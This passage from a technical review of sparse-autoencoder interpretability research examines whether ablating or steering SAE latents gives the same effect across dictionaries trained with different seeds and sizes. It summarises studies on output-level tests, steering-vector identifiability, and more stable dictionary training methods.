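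Near-duplicate latents can have similar effects but be active on different tokens. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, Zhang and Wang found one latent for "the" and another for possessives such as "whose", with a decoder cosine of 0.74. In their sample, one was active on 316 tokens and the other on 57, but only seven tokens activated both. When they added equal amounts of each direction in 18 prompts, the two effects on the model's output had a cosine of 0.94. Steering with either latent would do nearly the same thing here, but ablating one would leave most of the other's contributions in place. An engineer who matches latents across dictionaries by decoder cosine alone could easily pick the wrong one of such a pair.

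### Repeating the edit at two or three sizes

The practical check is to repeat the edit on the same inputs in a dictionary several times smaller and in one several times larger. The number of active latents should stay about the same at first, so that dictionary size is the main thing that changes. Dictionaries of different sizes also start from different random weights, so it helps to measure how much the edit varies between two seeds at the original size. Only disagreement well beyond that level is evidence that size matters.

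If the edits agree at every size, the choice of size probably doesn't matter for those inputs, although every dictionary might still merge the same two concepts. If they disagree, the pattern suggests what to do next:

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The edit in the larger dictionary works on only part of the relevant text | Splitting | Find the related latents and edit them together |
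| The edit in the larger dictionary also removes something that often accompanies the concept | Composition | Test inputs where the two occur separately, and try replacing the concept instead of removing it |
| The edit fails on a few particular words or topics | Absorption | Find which latents are active there, or try a Matryoshka SAE |
| The smaller dictionary has no counterpart | The smaller dictionary is incomplete | Rely on the larger sizes |
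| The edit in the smaller dictionary has wider side effects | The smaller dictionary merges concepts | Use the larger dictionary, and check it for gaps |
| The small and large dictionaries agree but the middle one does not | Too few active latents at the middle size | Retrain the middle size with more active latents |

These causes can occur together, so the engineer should test the suspected one directly. For example, if also ablating the related latents doesn't remove the disagreement, splitting doesn't fully explain it. If the disagreement remains unexplained, the engineer should report the edit's effect at each dictionary size and name the dictionary that produced each result.

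## Testing whether the edit carries over to another dictionary

The most direct way to check whether an edit has the same effect when repeated in a second dictionary is to make each edit separately, run the rest of the model, and compare the outputs. Li did this for SAEs trained on vision encoders.

### Ablating a latent and its match

Li used DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, and SigLIP, an encoder trained on images paired with text. In each of three settings, he trained five ReLU SAEs from different seeds and picked 128 latents at random from each. Every latent had a match in each of the other four SAEs, which made 2,560 pairs per setting. He chose ablation over steering because ablation doesn't require choosing a strength. For each pair, he ablated the two latents separately and compared the resulting changes in the encoder's final output on 500 images that no SAE had trained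 on. A pair passes this output test if the relative squared error ε is at most 0.25.

In the table, a match is strong if the decoder directions and the encoder rows both have a cosine above 0.7.

| Setting | Latents active per token | Strong matches | Pairs that pass | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 layer 6, 6,144 latents | 552 | 512 | 304 | 12% |
| SigLIP layer 11, 6,144 latents | 223 | 1,338 | 1,057 | 41% |
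| DINOv2 layer 11, 3,072 latents | 76 | 2,016 | 1,790 | 70% |

Li developed the test on a fourth setting, DINOv2 layer 11 with 6,144 latents, where 41% of pairs passed. Each of the other three settings changes one thing. Switching to SigLIP made almost no difference, halving the dictionary raised the share to 70%, and moving to layer 6 lowered it to 12%. One comparison of each kind is not enough to establish general rules, but the results show that no single pass rate applies to all SAEs. The exact bound matters less than the setting, since a much stricter bound of 0.1 lowered the share from 12% to 7.5% at DINOv2 layer 6 and from 70% to 61% in the smaller dictionary at layer 11.

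Chance does not explain the passes. When the second SAE had decoder directions frozen at random values, none of the 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. Li also trained SAEs on Gaussian vectors with the same covariances as the real activations. Only one of 5,120 pairs with these SAEs passed, so shared covariances alone do not explain the agreement. He then kept the trained SAEs but paired each latent with another latent's match, and none of 4,608 such pairs passed.

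No weak match passed in any of the three settings. The second dictionary might have split the first latent into several narrower ones, so Li tried two kinds of replacement that could combine latents from the second SAE. One used up to eight latents, chosen one at a time to imitate the first latent's contribution. The other was a weighted sum of all the latents. Even with the weighted sum, at most 11 weak matches passed in any setting, out of 544 to 2,048 per setting, so splitting explains few of these failures.

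Strong matches often failed too. At DINOv2 layer 6, 208 of the 512 strong matches (41%) missed the bound, as did 21% and 11% in the other two settings. A count of "shared" latents that uses a cosine threshold of 0.7 would include all of these failed matches.

Ablations that carry over to one other SAE tend to carry over to the rest. At DINOv2 layer 6, 50 of the 640 latents passed with their matches in all four other SAEs. If every latent had the same 12% chance of passing with each SAE, probably none would have passed with all four. This fits the seed studies, in which some latents reappear reliably and others hardly ever do.

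Li also tried to check whether latents that pass keep their meaning. He named a latent after an object category if that category covered at least half of its activation, but more than nine in ten latents got no name. Both latents had names in only 30 of the failing pairs, and in 29 of those the names were the same. This small sample shows that two latents can share a name even when ablating them has clearly different effects.

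### Predicting the result at the edited layer

Running the later layers for every pair is slow, so Li used a faster test based on the layer error, which is the relative squared error at the edited layer. It equals 1 + r² − 2rcρ, where c is the decoder cosine, ρ measures whether the two latents are active on the same tokens in the same proportions, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. The error is small only if all three are close to 1. For example, c = 0.97, ρ = 0.90 and r = 0.85 give an error of 0.24, which barely meets the bound.

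For given c and ρ, the lowest error is 1 − (cρ)², reached when r = cρ. The error can therefore meet the 0.25 bound only if cρ is at least 0.866. Two latents with a decoder cosine of 0.8 will exceed the bound at the edited layer even if they are active on exactly the same tokens.

Li compared two rules for predicting which pairs pass the output test. The first uses only directions and predicts a pass when the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine is at least 0.71. These thresholds were fitted in the development setting. The rule was wrong on 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. The second rule predicts a pass when the layer error is at most 0.25, and it was wrong on 23 to 34. Li added the second rule after seeing the main results, but it also made fewer errors than the first on new images and on a second sample of latents.

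ρ seems to provide most of the predictive power. A rule with a threshold fitted to ρ alone made 41 to 57 errors per setting on new images, while one using r alone made 328 to 1,102. But strict cosine thresholds also did well. Li had planned to check whether the output test was more consistent with itself than with the cosine rule by a margin set in advance. The test met this margin in one setting, by a single pair, and in no setting on new images. The main practical problem is that the cosine threshold of 0.7 is too loose, since a much stricter one identifies most of the ablations that carry over.

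Later layers can still amplify a difference that is small by layer error. One pair in the smaller dictionary had a layer error of 0.18 but an output error of 0.45, and the disagreement persisted on a third set of images. For an engineer, accepting such a pair is the more dangerous mistake because the edit only appears reproducible. Li recommends screening by layer error and running the output test on edits whose final effect matters. At DINOv2 layer 6, after a shared run up to that layer, computing the layer error took 0.01 seconds per pair and the output test took about 1.1 seconds.

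### Evidence from language models

Nobody seems to have repeated this test on language-model SAEs trained from different seeds. Li cites Cao and colleagues, who matched latents across the layers of a language model and checked the matches by swapping one latent for the other, but they compared layers rather than training runs.

The closest evidence comes from *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They studied latents that are active on a single word and its variants, so latents from different SAEs can be paired by word without comparing directions. When they ablated these latents, the word's logit (the score that a model turns into a probability) fell in 178 of 208 combinations of SAE and layer.

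The effects differed between families of SAEs. Ablations in Google's GemmaScope SAEs and in some BatchTopK SAEs did lasting damage. After ablations in LlamaScope, a public set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, the word returned to within twice its former rank 96–98% of the time. Cho and colleagues report that such differences remain between SAEs trained on the same base model. Changing only the activation function reversed the difference, so they suspect that other parts of the training recipe cause it.

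This is good evidence that "ablate the latent for this word" can be a different edit in different SAEs, even when there is little doubt about the label. It doesn't show how often the edit would differ between two SAEs trained the same way from different seeds. Li's pass rates varied too much between settings within vision encoders to be applied to language models.

### Different vectors with the same effect on a behaviour

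Two edits can also differ at the edited layer but change the model's behaviour in the same way, in which case a low decoder cosine would exaggerate their disagreement. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue that this is normal for steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to an activation to change a trait such as politeness, often without an SAE.

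Their proof uses a linear approximation. Let h be the activation and o(h) the model's logits. For a small strength α,

$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

where the matrix J describes how each logit responds to small changes in each entry of h. If some vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so steering with v + v₀ changes the logits in the same way as steering with v. Every multiple of v₀ works as well, which gives infinitely many equivalent steering vectors.

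The algebra is right, but the result depends on such a v₀ existing. J has a row for every token in the vocabulary and far fewer columns, so there may be no direction with exactly zero effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that many directions probably have very little effect, a plausible but weaker claim. J also changes with the prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may have one on another. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that the proof does not cover strong edits, for which the linear approximation fails.

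Their experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each of five traits, they averaged the difference in activations between 50 pairs of contrasting prompts to get a vector v. They then added a random vector perpendicular to v, steered with the sum, and had classifiers score the trait in the output. The scores differed from those for v alone by about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible difference. Vectors from a different extraction method also gave similar scores, even when they pointed in very different directions, as for sentiment in Llama, where the cosine between the two vectors was −0.54.

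Equal scores on one trait are weak evidence that two edits are the same. Llama's activations have 4,096 entries, so a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with the direction that most affects a trait score. Adding a random vector to the edit v should therefore barely change the score, even if it greatly changes other outputs. If the random vector is as long as v, the relative squared error at the edited layer is 1, the same as if the edit were left out.

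A comparison of logits in an earlier version of the paper supports this reading. Venkatesh and Kurapath divided the change in logits from adding a perpendicular vector by the change from replacing v with a random vector of equal length. The ratio averaged 0.70 over six combinations of model and trait, and they took values below 1 as a sign of equivalence. But replacing v changes the activation √2 times as much as adding a perpendicular vector of the same length, so the ratio would be 0.71 even in a model where every direction affected the logits equally. The most likely next token also changed in 4% to 19% of cases.

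If the linear approximation holds, vectors that point in nearly opposite directions, as the two sentiment vectors do, should usually push a trait in opposite directions. Their similar scores could mean that neither vector moved the trait much, so a comparison of two edits should always include the unedited model.

A behavioural score can't identify the vector that produced it, so the general warning still holds. In the earlier example, where one coordinate measures danger and the other formality, changing (3, 1) to (0, 1) or to (0, −1) removes danger equally well, but the relative squared error between the edits is 0.44. Li compares the whole output, which is much harder to match by accident. Some of his pairs pass at the output after missing the bound at the edited layer, such as one with errors of 0.22 and 0.35, but no weak match passed.

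The abstract of *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* lists sparsity and statistical independence among the assumptions that could make a steering vector unique. SAEs rely on similar assumptions, so a latent's direction is more likely to be unique than a difference between average activations. The abstract also lists agreement across prompt environments and layers, which an engineer can check more easily.

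### Successful edits with random dictionaries

A dictionary can also be useful for editing even if training has hardly shaped it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose weights are partly random, using Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. One baseline freezes the decoder directions at random values, another freezes the encoder rows, and a third, "soft-frozen", keeps each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

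The editing test, RAVEL, uses facts about things such as cities. The researchers encode the word "Paris", replace some of its latent values with those for "Tokyo", and decode the result. A learned mask determines which latents they replace. The edit succeeds if it changes the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but leaves its answer for the language as French. The score averages how well the edit changes the target fact and how well it preserves the others.

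| BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B | RAVEL score |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | about 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | about 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.63 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57–0.62 |

The directions in the soft-frozen decoder are not purely random. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with some other direction, so the decoder can still learn a lot. The fully frozen decoder is therefore the cleaner baseline. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would preserve every fact and change none. Relative to that score, the frozen decoder achieves roughly a third to a half of the trained SAE's improvement.

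These results don't necessarily conflict with the output test, in which no ablation carried over to an SAE with random directions. The output test compares two particular latents, whereas RAVEL searches for a combination of latents that produces a given change, and a large enough set of random directions can supply many combinations. SAEs can therefore score well on RAVEL even if every seed produces a different set of latents. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as proof that SAEs learn nothing.

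### Why a latent with a clear label may steer badly

Engineers usually find a latent by its label, which mostly describes the text that activates it. But they often steer on inputs that would never activate the latent, and the effect depends on how later layers process its decoder direction.

Even a latent with a very clear meaning can have little effect on the output. In the data of Cho and colleagues, ablating a latent for a single number changed that number's logit by more than 0.1 in 58% of cases, but ablating a latent for an ordinary noun did so in only 13%. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) compares latents flagged as semantic with others that were active at the same position and had decoder directions of similar length. Removing a flagged latent typically moved the logit of its target token by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, while removing the other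 latent moved it by 0.02 to 0.12. This comparison favours the flagged latents because the target tokens were associated with them, but the flagged latents also had a far larger effect on the whole next-token distribution. A latent can therefore be active without mattering much to the output. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents often have weak effects, though many of them have good explanations.

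In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared interpretability and steering across 90 SAEs on three language models. A language model judged whether the steered text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The steering score was the harmonic mean of these three ratings, so a zero on any of them made the score zero. A latent with a perfect label can therefore score badly if steering it strongly enough to express the concept ruins the text.

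The rank correlation between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.30. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was higher (0.54) in SAEs with about 50 active latents per token, and absent or slightly negative in those with 520 or more. Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This improved steering scores by about 53% over an earlier selection method, and the correlation with interpretability disappeared among the selected latents. The correlations suggest choosing latents by their effect on the output, but they compare whole SAEs, so they do not measure how well a label predicts steering within one dictionary.

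The labels may be part of the problem. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that when the researchers labelled latents differently, SAEs steered about as well as LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning a model with small added matrices.

### Predicting strength and side effects

Testing every candidate latent at many strengths is slow. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tried to use the dictionary alone to predict the strength needed. For latents related to refusal, they found the smallest tested strength at which each raised the model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. They compared this strength with the latent's average decoder cosine with its 50 nearest neighbours, a measure of how crowded its surroundings were.

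Latents in crowded regions usually needed less strength. The rank correlation between crowding and the strength needed was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, −0.29 at the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, and about −0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B. Crowding did not predict the strength needed near the end of Gemma-2-2B, or in Qwen3-8B among latents that reached the threshold. The correlations only help rank latents by the strength they need, since crowding explained almost none of the variation in the actual strengths.

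Khan and colleagues suggest that steering along one direction also pushes the model along similar directions, some of which promote refusal too. The neighbours of easily steered latents were indeed about 3.4 times as aligned with the average refusal direction. But the neighbours can't make a latent easier to steer, because steering adds the same vector whatever else is in the dictionary. Crowding must instead reflect something about the model, such as a region of activation space where it represents many related distinctions. Measured crowding also depends on the dictionary, averaging 0.19 in an SAE with about 16,000 latents and 0.32 in one with about 65,000.

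If crowded latents are easy to steer because they affect related concepts, they may also have more side effects. Khan and colleagues did not test this, but *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) provides some evidence. Duan steered with 300 latents in each of four models and counted how many latents in a later SAE changed noticeably. In GPT-2, crowding had a rank correlation of 0.47 with this count.

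The best predictor differed between models. In Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B, the count was most closely related to the strength of the decoder direction's direct effect on the logits. Duan combined several statistics to pick latents that should steer cleanly, then tested them on new text. In GPT-2, the chosen latents had more consistent effects and fewer side effects than those predicted to be messy. In Pythia, their effects were more consistent but they didn't have fewer side effects. The reverse was true in Llama, with 0.21 changed latents per unit of effect instead of 0.28. When he replaced Llama's SAEs with ones four times as large, the statistics still predicted side effects, but using them to choose latents improved only consistency.

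These predictions can shorten a list of candidates, but they can't replace testing the edit. The number of side effects counted also depends on which SAE the engineer uses at the later layer, so it is safer to measure side effects on the model's outputs as well.

### Running the test on a language model

The following procedure adapts the output test to one latent in a language model. Steps 3 and 5 differ from Li's method, so the pass rates he found are not directly comparable with results from this procedure.

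1. Before looking at another dictionary, write down the edit, the error you will accept and the behaviours you will measure. Set aside separate texts for finding the counterpart and for testing it. Both should include passages where the latent is active, similar passages without the concept, and ordinary text.

2. Train several SAEs from new seeds on the same activations with the same settings. Check that they reconstruct about as well as the original and have a similar number of dead latents.

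3. In each new SAE, list the latents whose decoder directions are closest to the original's. For an ablation, choose the one with the lowest layer error on the first set of texts.

4. On the second set of texts, compute c, ρ, r and the layer error. If the error is high, these three numbers show why. For steering at equal strength, only c matters. For a clamp, compare the two added vectors directly.

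5. Make each edit separately and record the change in logits at the edited tokens and all later ones. Subtract the average logit at each position first, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Then compute ε from the two sets of changes. Do this even when the layer error is low if the edit is important.

6. Repeat the comparison with another latent's counterpart and with a random vector of the same length as the edit. An unrelated edit with an equally large effect scores about 2. If these controls also score below your limit, the test is too easy.

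7. Measure the target behaviour with no edit and with each edit. Agreement between the edits means little if neither changes the behaviour. Then measure related and unrelated behaviours, along with fluency.

8. Report ε for every seed, including the worst one, and say how many SAEs had no good counterpart. Also compute ε on the texts that matter most, because a low average can hide a large difference on rare inputs. If the target behaviour changes equally but ε is high, describe the edits as different ways to change that behaviour and report the side effects of each.

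## Choosing between single latents, groups, subspaces and steadier dictionaries

When an edit to one latent does not transfer to other dictionaries, an engineer can switch to a latent that also appears in dictionaries trained from other seeds, edit several latents together, remove the whole subspace they span, or train a new dictionary by a method meant to produce the same latents every time. These options differ in how much work they take and how narrowly the edit can target a concept.

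### Keeping only latents that reappear

The simplest option is to keep the dictionary and avoid latents that do not reappear when the SAE is retrained with other seeds. Identifying them takes many training runs, but a classifier may reduce this work. Gerasimov and colleagues trained one to recognize unstable latents from their decoder directions alone. It worked about as well on SAEs from other seeds as on the one it was trained on, with F1 scores of roughly 0.7 (1 is perfect). After stability has been measured for one SAE, the classifier can therefore flag possibly unstable latents in another SAE on the same layer, but it is not accurate enough to confirm which ones are unstable.

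They also built a dictionary out of reproducible latents. They pooled the decoder directions of several SAEs, skipping any direction with a cosine of 0.7 or more to one already in the pool, and started a new SAE from the 16,384 directions that had reappeared most often. After training on only about 2 million tokens, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. An SAE started from the least reproducible directions did worse than one started from random weights and trained for just as long.

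The pooled dictionary's latents had better explanations, but it was slightly worse for editing. It scored 0.258 and 0.090 on two standard ablation tests, compared with 0.269 and 0.107 for an ordinary SAE. The brief training also made some latents less reproducible, so an engineer should check the chosen latent again afterwards.

The pooling threshold is also loose. Two latents with a cosine of 0.74 can be active on different tokens, as with "the" and "whose" in the earlier example, but pooling keeps only whichever comes first. Two teams that pool the same SAEs in a different order could end up with directions whose cosine is as low as 0.7, well below the 0.875 needed for steering.

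Another way to use several seeds is to keep all their latents. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, averaged the reconstructions of eight SAEs, a method they call naive bagging. The result is equivalent to one large SAE that contains every latent, with each latent's contribution divided by eight. Ablating one latent therefore removes only an eighth of what it would remove in its own SAE, and removing a concept requires finding that latent's counterparts in the other seven SAEs.

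This may explain a poor result in their test of removing gender bias. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They ablated the 20 latents most closely linked to gender. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means matching the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. Naive bagging scored 0.021, while a single SAE with the same total number of latents scored 0.047. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that the bagged dictionary had more than 20 similar latents for gender, so ablating 20 left others in place.

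On Gemma-2-2B, naive bagging scored 0.63 for stability and the single large SAE scored 0.27. But bagging doesn't change how each SAE trains, so it can't make any individual latent more reproducible. The score uses each latent's closest match anywhere in the other runs, and a run made of eight SAEs gives each latent eight independent chances of a match.

Their other method, boosting, trains each SAE on the error left by the previous ones. It removed gender bias best, with a score of 0.066, and reconstructed activations most accurately. But every later SAE depends on the seeds of all the earlier ones, and the eight SAEs have to train one after another.

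### Editing a group of latents

If two dictionaries divide the same content differently, editing all the latents that share it can give the same result in both. For a group G, ablation subtracts

$$\sum_{i \in G} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

and only this total has to agree. In the earlier example with dictionaries A and B, ablating one latent gave different results, but ablating both gave the same one.

Researchers often group latents by hand when they draw attribution graphs, which trace how latents in one layer affect latents in later layers. They merge latents with similar meanings into one node and edit them together. This makes the graph readable, but the grouping depends on judgment, so someone using another dictionary needs a written rule to form the corresponding group.

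Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, propose such a rule for steering. It goes down a list of latents ranked by how differently they behave on examples with and without the target behaviour, selecting each latent and its nearest neighbours by decoder cosine until the group is large enough. Neighbours that are less similar to the main latents get less weight. Including neighbours is meant to recover latents that feature splitting has separated, some of which rank low even though they steer well.

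They had good reason to doubt the ranking, because adding more top-ranked latents improved steering at first, but then the success rate levelled off or fell. They also kept the top 50 latents and drew another 50 at random from the next 100, and some of these groups beat the top 100. Including neighbours raised the success rate by an average of about 1.4 percentage points across 24 comparisons, and by 4.5 at most. These gains are small, and the experiments do not test whether the rule finds equivalent groups in two dictionaries.

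Larger groups of latents depend less on the dictionary. Suppose an engineer weights every latent by the difference between its average values on the two sets of examples. The weighted sum of all the decoder directions is then the difference between the two average reconstructions. For any accurate SAE, this is close to the difference between the average activations, which doesn't involve a dictionary. So a group of several hundred latents may steer reproducibly, but it provides little evidence about what any one of them means.

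A group is less promising as a replacement for a single latent, because when a latent had only a weak match in another dictionary, Li rarely found a group there that matched it well. He did not test how often a group in one dictionary has an equivalent group in another.

### Removing a shared subspace

When seeds agree on a plane or a larger subspace but choose different directions within it, the engineer can remove everything in the subspace. Let U be a matrix whose r columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning it. The edit is

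$$x' = x - UU^{\top}x$$

Any other set of perpendicular unit vectors for the same subspace can be written as UQ, where Q is a rotation or reflection and $QQ^{\top} = I$. The result does not change, because

$$(UQ)(UQ)^{\top} = U QQ^{\top} U^{\top} = UU^{\top}$$

The decoder directions don't have to be perpendicular, since standard methods can compute U from any set of directions that spans the subspace. The two "pet" and "dog" dictionaries in the earlier example span the same plane, so with either dictionary, projecting out that plane removes the same vector, p + q, from the activation for a text about a dog.

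Projecting out a subspace doesn't use the encoder, so it avoids unstable codes but is less selective than ablating latents. The third latent in the first toy dictionary, with direction (0.6, 0.8), is inactive on the activation (0.5, 0), so ablating it does nothing, but projecting out its direction removes (0.18, 0.24). The projection also removes whatever other latents and the reconstruction error contribute along the subspace.

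Projecting out a subspace also can't separate the concepts inside it. An engineer who projects out the "pet" and "dog" plane can't remove dogs and keep pets. Projecting out the time-of-day circle erases every hour, not just 2 a.m. Setting the subspace's coordinates to their average instead of zero is less likely to produce an unusual activation and is just as independent of the basis, but it loses the same distinctions.

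In practice, the two subspaces will agree only approximately. Let P and P′ be the two projection matrices, each of rank r, and let s be the average share of a vector's squared length in one subspace that the other captures. If the activations vary equally in all directions around zero, Li's relative squared error at the edited layer is

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}\big((P-P')^2\big)}{r} = 2(1-s)$$

So s must be at least 0.875 to meet his bound of 0.25. Two unrelated 500-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space have an s of about 0.65, which gives an error of 0.70. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the engineer should compute the error on real text.

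The shared region that Gerasimov and colleagues found for unstable latents in GPT-2 is much too large to project out, because removing it would destroy most of the activation. A useful edit needs a small subspace tied to one concept. In artificial data with directions crowded into one plane, they partly recovered the individual directions by clustering inputs that activated only one unstable latent, so the lost precision may not always be permanent. Their subspace comparisons use decoder directions, though, and do not show how projecting out a subspace would affect a language model.

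### Training dictionaries to agree

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) restricts where decoder directions can point. It groups the training activations into clusters with k-means, then requires every decoder direction to be a weighted average of the cluster means, or centroids, apart from a small permitted deviation. On the vision encoder DINOv2, matched directions from different runs had an average cosine of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for a TopK SAE, and the two SAEs explained almost the same amount of variance.

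Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, attribute this agreement largely to initialization. Every archetypal run begins with the same centroids as its decoder directions, so the dictionaries are identical before training. To test this, they gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same initialization. Distance in the table is 1 minus the average matched cosine, so lower values mean closer agreement.

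| Dictionary and starting point | Distance, DINOv2 | Variance explained, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160M | Variance explained, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random | 0.433 | 57% | 0.200 | 94% |
| Archetypal, centroids | 0.243 | 54% | 0.170 | 76% |
| TopK, centroids | 0.068 | 57% | 0.112 | 91% |

In another experiment on Pythia-160M, Brzozowski and Chung initialized TopK and archetypal SAEs the same way, with a different random dictionary in each run. The TopK dictionaries matched more closely across runs. After 50 million tokens, the average distance to the nearest direction in the other run was about 0.17 for TopK SAEs and 0.35 for archetypal SAEs, so the archetypal constraint seemed to slow convergence.

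They also found a problem with measuring agreement by cosine. If activations lie far from zero, all the centroids point partly towards the average activation, which is enough to make them look similar. The average cosine between different centroids was 0.36 on Pythia and 0.30 on DINOv2, and subtracting the average activation brought both close to zero. These experiments cover only one class of images, one language-model layer and one group of settings, but they show that the original comparison did not isolate the effect of the constraint. Gerasimov and colleagues also report that they couldn't get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs on text.

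Ordered SAEs extend the Matryoshka idea from a few nested sizes to every size. Each prefix of the latents (the first alone, the first two together, and so on) has to reconstruct the input as well as it can. This works well in the simpler case of a linear autoencoder with fewer latents than dimensions. Ordinary training finds the subspace with the most variance but can use any axes for it. Requiring perpendicular axes and good reconstruction from every prefix picks out the principal components in order.

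In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) found a more limited benefit for sparse dictionaries. On Gemma-2-2B, the early latents of ordered SAEs were more consistent across seeds than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but the late latents and the dictionary as a whole were less consistent. An ordered SAE is therefore most useful when the target concept has an early latent. The ordering does not help with edits, because matching already ignores the order of latents.

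Nelson and colleagues modified the TopK SAE to meet the conditions of their uniqueness theorem more closely. They let latents take negative values, penalized overlap between directions likely to be active together, and refined the code over several steps. All three changes together worked best on artificial data, but on Pythia-160M, allowing negative values alone worked best. It raised the average decoder cosine from 0.81 to 0.87 and cut the difference between matched codes from 49% of their typical length to 21%. Adding the overlap penalty slightly reduced this gain, and the refined encoder lowered the cosine to 0.80.

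Allowing latents to take negative values makes ablation harder to interpret. A single latent might represent formal wording when positive and informal wording when negative, so ablating it removes both. In a test of removing spurious signals by ablation, the version that differed only in allowing negative values scored 0.330, and the ordinary TopK SAE scored 0.381. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the test may favour TopK because a zero in TopK clearly means the concept is absent.

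*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* tests a simpler change, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. In TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the percentage of live latents found across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But only 1,699 of the 16,384 latents in the SAE used for steering stayed live, so the number found across seeds rose much less, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. The researchers suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn much the same ones.

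The penalty also raised the share of successful steering attempts from 6.3% to 13.0% among latents for which a language model produced a valid explanation. All 300 sampled latents had a valid explanation without the penalty, but only 185 of 300 did with it. If steering with the other 115 had always failed, the success rate with the penalty would have been 8.0%. The penalty may well help, but the doubling applies only to latents with valid explanations.

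### When agreement is not evidence

If every run used the same seed, the runs would agree perfectly, but their agreement would not be evidence about the model. The same objection applies to any method that starts all runs at the same point or keeps them close together. Brzozowski and Chung therefore distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end, from stabilization, where they start apart and converge during training. Convergence is better evidence because the shared data must have caused it.

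Wang and colleagues trained ordered SAEs with the same seed on two different text collections, and matched directions had an average cosine of about 0.8. This agreement probably comes from the shared initialization. They suspect that the late latents hardly moved from their initial values. Comparing each trained latent with its own starting direction would catch this problem.

SAEs trained from different seeds can also agree on the wrong directions. In Wang and colleagues' artificial data with 100 known directions, ordinary SAEs had an average matched cosine of 0.57 with each other but only 0.48 with the true directions. Ordered SAEs scored 0.66 with each other and 0.81 with the true directions, so their advantage was larger when measured against the true directions than when measured by agreement across seeds.

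Testing whether a dictionary is correct requires an answer known independently of it. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects from known sets, trained dictionaries on a vision model's activations, and checked whether each object had a latent that detected it. On DINOv2, archetypal SAEs averaged 95% accuracy and TopK SAEs 81%. Brzozowski and Chung's criticism doesn't apply to this result, because the test doesn't rely on agreement between runs. However, the comparison did not include a TopK SAE started from the same centroids, so the starting point could explain this advantage too. Also, even if a latent detects an object, ablating that latent may not remove the object, or may remove other things as well.

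Publishing an SAE's weights is enough to let others repeat an edit exactly, so that goal alone does not require a steadier training method.

### Directions from labelled examples

An engineer who can supply examples with and without the concept may not need a dictionary. One method steers with the average difference in activations between the two sets, and another with the direction of a linear probe. Liu and colleagues compared both with four methods that steer with SAE latents. The table shows success rates in percent, with the four SAE methods given as a range. Knowledge conflicts are cases where the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training.

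| Model and task | No steering | Average difference | Probe | SAE latents | SAE latents with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, knowledge conflicts | 38 | 64 | 65 | 68–70 | 69–71 |
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 38 | 45 | 48 | 45–66 | 47–67 |
| Llama-2-7B, less toxic text | 63 | 68 | 71 | 72–81 | 74–85 |
| Gemma-2-2B, knowledge conflicts | 41 | 60 | 42 | 58–60 | 60 |
| Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | 39 | 42 | 45 | 44–50 | 46–51 |
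| Gemma-2-2B, less toxic text | 63 | 71 | 63 | 71–74 | 73–75 |

Using the dictionary helped substantially on two of the Llama tasks but not on Gemma's knowledge conflicts, where the average difference did slightly better than every SAE method. Besides a dictionary, the SAE methods needed labelled examples to select latents. Some of their advantage may come from stronger edits. On Llama's sentiment task, selecting latents by their average difference reduced the fluency score from 4.43 to 3.98, while the plain average difference reduced it only to 4.37.

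The average difference has a clear advantage in reproducibility because it involves no seed, so anyone with the same model, layer and examples gets the same vector. If two vectors are each computed from a different set of N pairs of examples from the same source, the expected relative squared error between them is about 2τ/N. Here τ is the variance of the individual differences divided by the squared length of their true average. If τ is 10, 80 pairs give an error of 0.25. More pairs reduce the error further, whereas longer training did not rid the GPT-2 SAEs of unstable latents.

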